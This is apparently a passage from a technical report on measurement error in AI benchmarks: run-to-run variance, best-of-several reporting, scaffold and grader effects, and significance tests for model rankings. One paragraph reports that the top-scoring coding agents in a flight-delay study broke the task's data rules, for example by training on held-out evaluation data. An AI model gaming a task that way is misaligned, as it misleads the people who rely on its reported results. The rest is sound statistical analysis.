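Agents on long tasks seem to be such a case. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% over ten runs of SWE-Bench Verified, with scores from 31.6% to 37.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, that implies a σ_w² of about 0.11, roughly half of the total variance, compared with about a quarter for the median model on LeetCode. Unlimited runs could narrow this agent's confidence interval for new tasks by almost 30%.

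Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at this level of noise, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These run counts apply to differences on the same 500 tasks, not to software repair in general.

How much an agent's score varies depends on how many tasks are borderline for it. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, describes an agent that completed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and 6 in none. Only two tasks changed between runs, and the score was 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, used a middling model, GLM-5.1, to show the variation. Half of its 32 test cases passed in some of the five runs and failed in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran five agents five times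 each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. Borderline tasks measure ability best, so a benchmark well matched to an agent's ability will also tend to be noisy.

Run-to-run variation mostly changes the order of models that rank close together. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, gives three rounds of scores for eight agents, most of them built on Chinese models. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 finished fifth to seventh in a different order each time, and GLM-5.2 scored 19.3%, 19.9% and 14.2%. Judged on the third round alone, GLM-5.2 would seem well behind the two DeepSeek models.

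Scores varied much more on LiveMCPBench, which tests agents on tasks that need many different software tools. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran its 95 tasks 23 times with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks solved) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of this variation comes from the grader, an AI model that writes new marking criteria on every run.

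Independent chance on each task probably doesn't explain all of this variation. If the tasks in a run are independent, the standard deviation between runs of 95 tasks with a mean of 69.4% can be at most 4.7 points, and it reaches that only if the agent has the same 69.4% chance on every task, which is very unlikely. With 23 runs, chance could explain the small excess over 4.7, but a more realistic mix of easy and hard tasks would give a figure well below it. Something probably moved many tasks in a run up or down together, such as a tool server outage. Adding tasks to the same run doesn't average out this kind of error, and testers can only find it by repeating the whole run.

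In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with a plain prompt. They also tested ten reasoning strategies, such as step-by-step work or a search through several partial solutions, on one fixed model. They ran every combination 30 times on six tasks, from number puzzles to sonnets. Differences between whole runs accounted for about 1% of the variance in the results for individual questions. About a quarter of the variance remained after they accounted for the task, the system, the question and several smaller factors. That is similar to the within-question share on LeetCode, although the two totals don't include quite the same things.

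That quarter was enough to change close rankings. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that need several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. Potatmitis and colleagues tried to reduce the variation with temperature zero, better prompts and more reasoning effort, but it stayed about the same. A perfect checker for partial solutions did reduce it in the number puzzles, so some of the variation came from the strategies' unreliable judgements of partial solutions.

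Some scoring systems magnify run-to-run noise. Codeforces, a programming contest website, gives contestants Elo ratings like those in chess, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) entered five models in eight past contests, three times each, and calculated the rating that matched each model's rank among the human contestants. MiniMax-M2's average rating across the contests was 1832, 1503 and 1483 in its three runs. The 349-point gap between the highest and lowest means odds of about 7.5 to one that the model's best run would finish ahead of its worst. Kimi K2's averages varied much less, from 1919 to 1948.

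The contests in Zheng and colleagues' collection have only about seven problems each, so solving one more can lift a model past a large share of the contestants. In one difficult contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its two ratings were 1,348 points apart. Zheng and colleagues also note that DeepSeek first published a Codeforces rating of 2029 for DeepSeek-R1 and that a later report gave 1530 for the same version. They can't say how much of that difference came from chance and how much from the choice of contests or the order of submissions.

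### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer who runs a benchmark several times can publish the average or the highest score. The highest score is too high on average, because choosing it favors lucky runs. If the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve, the expected excess depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation of the scores. The table gives the excess in standard deviations, and then in points at two noise levels, one from a typical configuration in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment and one from LiveMCPBench.

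| Runs | Expected excess of the best run over the mean | With a standard deviation of 1.5 points | With a standard deviation of 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 10.1 |

Real runs come fairly close to the table's predictions. DeepSWE-preview's best run of ten was 2.6 points above its mean, compared with 2.3 in the table. On LiveMCPBench, the best of 23 runs was 7.4 points above the mean, less than the 10 or so expected from a bell curve, because the unusual runs were mostly low-scoring.

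Smaller tests have noisier scores, so they allow more of this inflation. If one developer publishes its best of five runs on a test with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and an equally capable rival publishes a single run, the first will appear 1.7 points ahead on average. Averaging runs avoids the problem, and Terminal-Bench leaderboard scores are generally averages over several complete runs, according to Epoch AI. *Accelerate Bench* takes the median run for each task, which removes lucky runs but can hide rare successes. For example, its weakest agent, Hy3, has a reported score of 9.8%, lower than its score in any of its three rounds.

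A much bigger increase comes from counting a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. With five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview's score rises from 34.4% to 52.9%, though it solves 15.5% of tasks in all five. The any-success score is a reasonable measure when someone can easily try many times, as a hacker often can. By that measure, Kimi K3 solved the 32-step simulated attack, even though it succeeded in only one of ten attempts. An any-success score isn't comparable with another model's score from one attempt per task.

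Picking the best of several attempts can also bring a real gain if the thing picked keeps its quality, as a prediction program does, whereas a lucky benchmark score is little help in predicting the next run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of a scaffold and an open-weight model 52 times each, and measured the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on one set of flights and scored on another that the agents never saw, raised the median result from 0.741 to 0.749. Keeping the best of ten raised it to 0.755.

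When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the same data to compare two scaffolds on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from programs that had broken the task's data rules, for example by training on the flights meant for evaluation. Choosing the best run therefore selects for rule-breaking as well as luck, and a developer that publishes its best run should check how the model got that score.

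The frontier is the highest score that any model in a group has reached, so run-to-run noise tends to raise it. If five developers released equally capable models and each published the score from a single run, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five scores would on average be about 1.7 points above the models' true level. A follower with the same ability, also scored on a single run, would usually appear to be behind.

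## Prompts, scaffolds and graders: error that more questions do not remove

More questions reduce the error from the choice of questions, and more runs reduce the error from randomness. Neither reduces the error from the test setup. If a badly worded prompt lowers a model's score by five points on a test of 100 questions, it will lower it by about five on a test of 10,000.

The usual error bar gives no warning of this. Testers calculate it from how much the answers vary, and all the answers came from the same prompt, scaffold and grader. To measure the effect, a tester has to repeat the test with a different setup that is just as reasonable. If a model's scores under different setups have a standard deviation of σ_s, and the tester averages V setups over the same n questions, the standard error is roughly:

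SE² = p(1 − p)/n + σ_s²/V

More questions shrink only the first term. Messing estimated σ_s for scaffolds from 22,198 attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models, using six scaffolds. Apart from shifts shared by all models, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The table applies the formula to a model that scores 60% and gives the half-width of the 95% interval in points.

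| Tasks | Usual interval, ignoring the scaffold | One scaffold | Average of three scaffolds | Average of six scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | ±10.2 | ±12.3 | ±10.9 | ±10.6 |
| 500 | ±4.3 | ±8.1 | ±5.8 | ±5.1 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±7.0 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±6.9 | ±4.0 | ±2.8 |

With 89 tasks, the choice of scaffold adds little error because the choice of tasks adds much more, but with 5,000 tasks the scaffold accounts for nearly all the error. If a tester uses one scaffold and reports the usual confidence interval, that interval would contain the model's average score across scaffolds about 90% of the time with 89 tasks, 70% with 500 and 30% with 5,000.

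Messing found the same pattern with AI graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The 95% intervals based on one grader and one wording of the grading prompt were about right with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all graders and wordings only 78% of the time.

σ_s counts toward the error in a lag estimate because the estimate is a claim about the models, and the tester's scaffold is one of several that would have served equally well. It is not a sampling error in the ordinary sense, since nobody picks scaffolds at random. Other scaffolds are irrelevant to a user who cares only about how a model performs in one particular scaffold.

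### Which part of the setup matters

Messing's method, which he calls total evaluation error, divides the variance of an average score among its sources. The tester runs a small pilot that crosses several questions, prompt wordings, graders and temperatures, then fits a statistical model with a separate variance for each factor and for pairs of factors. How much each source contributes depends heavily on the test.

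One example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which AI graders decide whether a model's response is acceptable. Messing used three graders on 141 responses from four models. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between graders over particular responses for 16.7%, and differences in how graders reacted to the wording of the prompt for 12.4%. The choice of questions accounted for about a fifth. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature was also negligible.

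MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has an answer key and needs no grader. On this test, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt for 2.7%. Four wordings of the prompt gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the limit on answer length cut off many responses before the model had given one. Messing excluded this wording. If he had kept it and marked those responses as wrong, the prompt's share would have risen to 70%. Rewording a prompt may therefore have almost no effect until a version interferes with the marking, and then the prompt can account for most of the variance.

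Messing recommends averaging over whatever varies most. On AILuminate, using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts and repeating everything eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, adding questions was the best use of money. Once Messing had used all 200 questions, 30 in the pilot and 170 afterwards, spreading further calls over several prompts roughly halved the error compared with using only one.

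Averaging across setups removes only the errors that differ between them. If all three graders miss the same kind of harmful answer, their average contains the same error. Messing notes that checking whether graders are correct requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

### Two official scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without Z.ai's prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence level. That difference is about 4 to 12 times the standard errors CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 on the three mathematics tests, which range from 0.8 to 1.4 points.

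A shift of that size can change a lag. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025. In CAISI's May 2026 report, Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 92% on the same test. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored roughly 89% to 94%, so whether it is clearly ahead of a model four months older or about level with it depends largely on the prompt. On this test alone, the drop from removing the prompt equals roughly 270 to 380 points on CAISI's capability scale. The effect on GLM-5.2's overall capability value is much smaller, because few of the questions are mathematical and the models answer nearly all of those correctly.

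CAISI does not explain why the prompt helps or say whether the other models received it. An instruction to state an exact answer may just make answers easier to mark, as on MMLU. In that case the lower score would reflect marking errors, and CAISI would be right to use the prompt. But a tester who hadn't read Z.ai's documentation would have published the lower score with an equally small error bar.

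GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores are harder to explain. CAISI reported 21.4% ± 0.9, and about two weeks later UK AISI and CAISI jointly reported 24%. The chart in the joint report shows 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The 3-point difference is 3.3 times the standard error of the first score. If the second score's standard error is also 0.9, chance would produce a difference that large in only about one in fifty pairs of tests.

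It is not publicly known whether the setups differed. According to CAISI's July report, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, a testing framework, with a scaffold tuned to resemble the official one and a limit of 300 messages per task. It also turned on AutoNudge, which sends automatic messages to a model that stalls or stops early. The joint report gives no scaffold, message limit, nudging setting or number of runs for this test. A change in setup could explain the shift in the score. The printed error of 0.9 may also have been too small, since it seems to treat the 16 flags for each vulnerability as independent. Either way, the printed error is a poor guide to how far the score can move between two official reports. The shift equals about 30 points on CAISI's scale, about as much as the ±28 that CAISI gave for V4 Pro's overall capability.

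Published results for other models show how sensitive this test is. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, describe the original version, which runs every model in one common scaffold, with and without nudges. They also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Here are the scores from Lee and Brumley's public leaderboard in June 2026, with CAISI's July figures for the same two models:

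| Setup | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official scaffold | 29% | 68% | 39 |
| Official scaffold with nudges | 34% | 69% | 35 |
| Codex | 33% | not tested | |
| Codex with nudges | 41% | not tested | |
| CAISI's version, with nudges | 40.7% | 57.2% | 16.5 |

CAISI's version should come closest to the second row. But compared with that row, GPT-5.5 scored about 7 points higher in CAISI's test and Mythos Preview about 12 points lower, which halved the gap between them. CAISI tested both models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched off, which might have helped GPT-5.5 but wouldn't explain the lower score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the Claude models for the official leaderboard itself, and Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts. CAISI's table gives a standard error of 1.1 points for each model.

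### AI graders that change their minds

Tests with open-ended answers often use a second AI model as the grader. Testers usually try to keep the grader stable by fixing its version and setting its temperature to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much variation remains. Four graders, one from Google and three from Anthropic, marked the answers of ten models on three benchmarks. Each grader marked every answer ten times with the same settings.

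The graders still changed some verdicts between runs. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, and the grader compares each answer with a reference model's answer. On this set, the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 4.9% of its verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13%, and the least stable grader in the study changed 9.7%. The changes were concentrated on close calls. On items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, it flipped about 40% of the time.

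These flips had little effect on the main grader's ranking because some went in a model's favour and some against it, so they mostly averaged out. The set of models in the top three, the top five and so on was the same in all ten runs, and no model moved from beating the reference to losing to it. With the two less stable Claude Sonnet graders, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

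The benchmark's limited number of questions caused more uncertainty. For the main grader, 4 to 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. Ayyagari traced this to the choice of test questions, so even a perfectly consistent grader would not have separated those pairs. Adding questions reduces this part of the error, but rerunning the grader hardly helps.

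Replacing the grader had a much larger effect than rerunning it. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet graders ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although a length limit that cut off longer answers may explain some of that. On MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10, the average score differed by about 2 points depending on the grader. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner. In 12 pairs, the expected winner came out ahead in every run of the main grader, but in only 8 did it come out ahead with every grader that judged the pair. Rerunning one grader therefore shows how stable it is, but not whether another grader would agree.

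Error from model graders matters less for CAISI's lag estimates than for chatbot rankings. CAISI describes only one of the nine capability benchmarks in its July table, FrontierScience, as graded by a model. Most of the others have exact answers or automatic checks.

### Scaffolds, budgets and servers

On agent tests, the scaffold is usually the most important choice. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that differences in setup and model access make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found switching scaffolds on SWE-Bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15. In CAISI's July table, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, trails Mythos Preview, one of the strongest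 closed models, by 14 points on that benchmark. Switching scaffolds can therefore change one model's score by as much as the gap between these two models.

Budgets can affect models unequally too. CAISI allows 500,000 "weighted" tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million on its hacking and translation tests. Output tokens count in full and input tokens count for much less, so a model that reasons at length uses up its budget faster. Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns instead, arguing that cost limits penalise models with expensive tokens and time limits penalise models on slow servers. They note that some models got about eight times as many turns as others in another hacking benchmark with a two-hour limit. Z.ai adjusted for server speed when it ran that benchmark on its newer model, GLM-5.3, but the model still solved more of the 869 tasks in six hours (130) than in two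 (105).

The computer that runs the agent's programs also affects scores. Anthropic's 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from an experiment with six levels of resources. Raising resources to about three times the task's specification mainly prevented spurious crashes, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Raising them further let agents solve tasks they could not solve before. The first increase removes an error, but the second changes what the test measures, so a tester cannot just look up a neutral amount of memory.

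Open-weight models have an extra source of error because anyone can host them, and not every host does it well. Many hosts use quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory and can make the model slightly worse. The Decoder reports that the choice of host caused the widest swings in Epoch AI's tests, and shows GLM-4.6's scores on GPQA Diamond from 15 providers. Willison, a software developer, observed in August 2025 that knowing a host's quantization is not enough to predict how well a model performs there. Hosts can also make mistakes in a model's tool-call format.

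Poor hosting mostly makes the lag look longer, because it lowers only the open-weight scores. Testers use closed models through their developers, who have every reason to serve them properly. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the team behind the benchmark WeirdML, lists poor hosting among the reasons measured gaps may be too wide. CAISI avoids the problem by running open-weight models on its own servers. It used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

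Setup appears to matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI found that most of the GPQA scores developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 agreed closely with scores from its own standard setup. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so it has no scaffold and is simple to mark. Errors that affect all models alike do little harm to comparisons. When Buchanan and colleagues corrected faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

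### One setup for all models, or the best for each

Testers disagree about how to handle these choices. Some give every model the same setup. Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent, documented settings, and Lee and Brumley use a common scaffold for their headline results. Others give each model the setup that suits it best, which testers call elicitation.

The main argument for a common setup is that it lets the tester attribute the remaining difference to the models. Lee and Brumley left nudges out of their headline results because some models follow these messages and others ignore them, so the score would partly measure obedience. Their results support this concern. They counted the bugs, out of 41, on which a model got as far as building basic tools for an attack in at least one of three runs. Without nudges, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 16 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 13. With nudges, GPT-5.5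 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8, partly because about three times as many of Gemini's runs ended early in connection failures. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 stayed at 12.

Both versions treated all models identically, yet they put Gemini and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders. The common practice of giving every model the same scaffold cancels only the part of the scaffold's effect that the models share. With Messing's standard deviation of 3.5 points for the part specific to each model, the scaffold alone gives the difference between two models a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The 95% interval is then almost ±10 points, however many tasks there are. In his reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the leaderboard's published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. After he included the variation between scaffolds, the intervals separated none.

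The argument for testing each model in its best setup is that people don't use models in a neutral scaffold. A programmer who pays for GPT-5.5 will probably use it in Codex, and so will an attacker, as Lee and Brumley acknowledge. Codex raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 bugs to 20 at about a fifth of the cost per run. But the best setup found depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. If a developer tries its own model in six scaffolds and a rival's in one, Messing's figure implies an average advantage of about 4 points for the developer's model. Users benefit only if the winning scaffold also does better on new tasks.

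Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* mixes the two approaches in one table. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and credited it with every flag it captured in any of three runs. The other two scores match those in the joint report by UK AISI and CAISI, which does not describe that kind of scoring. According to Epoch AI, the official leaderboard uses the average over runs. The setup probably doesn't account for all of the 30-point gain, but the table doesn't show how much is due to the model. The scaffold's effect is easier to see on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Z.ai compares GLM-5.3's 88.2% in Claude Code with 81.0% for GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis lists that 81.0% as a result from a different scaffold, and gives GLM-5.2 82.7% in Claude Code. About 1.7 of the 7.2 points therefore come from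 the scaffold.

Testing all models with a common setup tends to lengthen the lag if the tester developed that setup with the leading closed models in mind. UK AISI says that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute made no special effort to get the best out of them. Tuning the setup for the follower shortens the lag, but the tester then has to tune it for the older leader as well. If the follower gets a 2026 scaffold and the leader keeps a score from the scaffold of its release date, some of the follower's apparent progress comes from the newer scaffold.

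CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and mathematics prompt for GLM-5.2, but a common scaffold for the agent tasks. This is defensible, because anyone can easily copy a developer's documented settings, whereas a custom scaffold takes work. But it means the 6-month lag for GLM-5.2 is based on something close to its best setup in mathematics and an ordinary one in software and hacking.

The most useful lag for a security agency is probably one that compares the best setups on both sides, since people can keep tuning an open-weight model for years after its release. A common setup is better for judging the quality of a developer's training, preferably with results averaged over several scaffolds. Testers can also vary one choice and check whether the lag changes. UK AISI did this with the token budget for its short hacking tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt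 and using a larger set of tasks. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched the same closed models at both budgets, so their lags of 4 and 5 months on those tasks don't depend on the smaller budget.

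## Testing whether one model is ahead, and how many reported leads pass

Even when two models are tested with the same setup, one can outscore the other by luck. To judge a lead, a tester divides the gap between the scores by the standard error of that gap. A ratio above 1.96 means the lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The ratio can also be converted into a p-value, the probability that equally capable models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one.

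### The standard error of a gap

Suppose each model answers its own random set of questions. The errors in the two scores are then independent, and the variances of independent errors add up even when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller gives the resulting unpaired formula:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Many readers check whether the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap, but this test is too strict. If both scores have a standard error of 2 points, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 7.8 points (twice 1.96 × 2). But the standard error of the gap is only 2.8 points, so any gap above 5.5 points is significant at the 5% level.

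Models usually answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap changes less. The paired formula takes this into account:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question. If r is 0.5 and the two scores have equal errors, the gap between them has the same standard error as either score. This seems typical. Wang compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of a paired gap is usually close to that of a single score.

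The paired formula requires question-by-question results. Most published tables give only a score and an error for each model, so outsiders have to use the unpaired formula, which usually makes leads look less certain than they are.

### A worked example

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, gave 13 models 413 questions about US law. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion set by the lawyers who wrote the question and all its citations were valid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.5% and GLM-5.2 scored 31.2%. Question by question, the results were:

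| | GLM-5.2 right | GLM-5.2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 right | 102 | 57 | 159 |
| Sonnet 4.6 wrong | 27 | 227 | 254 |
| Total | 129 | 284 | 413 |

The 95% intervals are 33.8% to 43.2% for Sonnet and 26.8% to 35.7% for GLM-5.2, so they overlap. The unpaired formula gives the 7.3-point gap a standard error of 3.3 points. The gap is 2.2 times its standard error and the p-value is 0.03, so the lead is narrowly significant.

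McNemar's test, a paired test from 1947, uses only the 84 questions that exactly one model answered correctly, because the other 329 don't favor either model. If the models were equally capable, each would be equally likely to be the one that answered any of the 84 correctly. Sonnet would then get about 42 of them right, with a standard deviation of 4.6. It got 57 right, which is 3.3 standard deviations more, and the p-value is 0.001.

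The paired formula gives nearly the same answer. The correlation between the two models' results is 0.56, which reduces the standard error of the gap to 2.2 points and gives a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.6 points. For the same data, the p-value is 0.03 without pairing and 0.001 with it.

Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question. The error formula for a single run already includes ordinary chance in the answers, so their warning that their error estimates leave out run-to-run variation is too pessimistic.

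### How many questions a gap needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall short of that threshold about half the time, and the tester will miss the lead. To detect it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. For a true gap of δ and a variance of σ_D² in the difference between the two models' results on a question, this means:

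n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_D² / δ²

For questions marked right or wrong, σ_D² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2r√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)). The table gives the number of questions for two models whose scores lie on either side of 50% or 80%, with one attempt per question. A correlation r of zero corresponds to testing the two models on different questions.

| True gap | Near 50%, r = 0 | Near 50%, r = 0.5 | Near 80%, r = 0 | Near 80%, r = 0.5 |
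|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 | 25,100 | 12,600 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 | 2,790 | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 780 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 points | 390 | 190 | 250 | 130 |

Almost no benchmark can show whether a one-point lead is real. SWE-Bench Verified, the largest test in CAISI's July 2026 table with 489 tasks, can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points when scores are near 80%, but less reliably once the tester allows for its tasks coming from only 12 code repositories. OTIS-AIME 2025, with 30 problems, can reliably detect a gap of about 25 points when scores are near 50%.

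Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 times. Kotawala also found that it is easy to underestimate the number of questions a paired test needs. Several popular calculators give the number for an unpaired test in a form that already leaves out a factor of two, so multiplying it by 1 − r to allow for pairing gives only half the questions needed. For scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation r of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028.

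Repeated runs help much more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Subtracting one model's results from the other's cancels much of the variation in question difficulty, so run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the noise that remains. In Wang's paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was typically greater than the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5.

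### Many comparisons at once

A 5% error rate applies to one comparison. If two equally capable models took nine independent tests, the chance that at least one test would show a significant gap would be 37%. A ranking of 13 models contains 78 pairs, so about four pairs would appear to differ significantly even if all the models were equal.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction is less strict and still keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. With nine tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 models by the performance of the code they write, applies Holm's correction to the 78 pairs on each measure. A model is a "tied leader" if no other model significantly beats it, so several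 can share first place. One of the paper's two competitions has only 10 problems, so the corrected tests have little power to distinguish the models there.

On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the correction has little effect when the gaps are large. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* compared its top model, Claude Opus 5.5, with each of the others using a paired permutation test. This test repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen tasks and counts how often the swapped data produce a gap as large as the real one. After Holm's correction, Opus 5.5 was significantly ahead of every model except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points and outscored it on 82 of the 100 tasks.

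Ranks can have confidence intervals too. A tester resamples the questions with replacement and ranks all the models again on the same resampled questions. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ranks form its interval. In Zhou and colleagues' test on programming problems, the intervals for 15 of the 16 models covered two to four positions, so a model listed third might have an interval from first to fourth.

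Checking a leaderboard repeatedly as its owners add results also raises the chance of seeing a false lead. When Kotawala used a method that stays valid under continual checking, the evidence required to establish a lead roughly doubled, and one more pair of neighbouring models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro became unresolved.

### Equal models and unresolved ones

A gap that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equal. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points with a p-value of 0.20. The 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7 points, so GPT-6 Astra could be slightly ahead or almost ten points behind. The 5% significance threshold is also only a convention, and whether a result near it passes can depend on the version of the test used. In Kotawala's example, Google's gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on a test with 10,042 questions.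 One standard version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054.

To show that two models are about equal, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin on both sides. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one against a large lead and one against a large deficit. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fail with a margin of 5 points, since their 90% interval is roughly −1 to +8. The results show neither a significant difference nor equivalence, and a larger test is needed to find out which is true.

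Showing that two models are equal takes slightly more data than showing that they differ. If two models are truly equal and score near 50%, with a correlation of 0.5, a tester needs about 860 questions for an 80% chance of confirming that they are within 5 points of each other. The main weakness of the method is that the tester must judge how large a gap still counts as equal. A tester who chooses this margin after seeing the data can make almost any pair look equal.

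### GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.5

CAISI's July 2026 table gives scores and standard errors for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on nine tests. CAISI does not publish results for individual questions, so the calculation below uses the unpaired formula. PUMaC 2024 and SMT 2025 are mathematics tests with 55 and 58 problems, respectively.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap | SE of gap | Gap ÷ SE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
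| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 1.4 | 13.6 | below 0.001 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | below 0.001 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 | below 0.001 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
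| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

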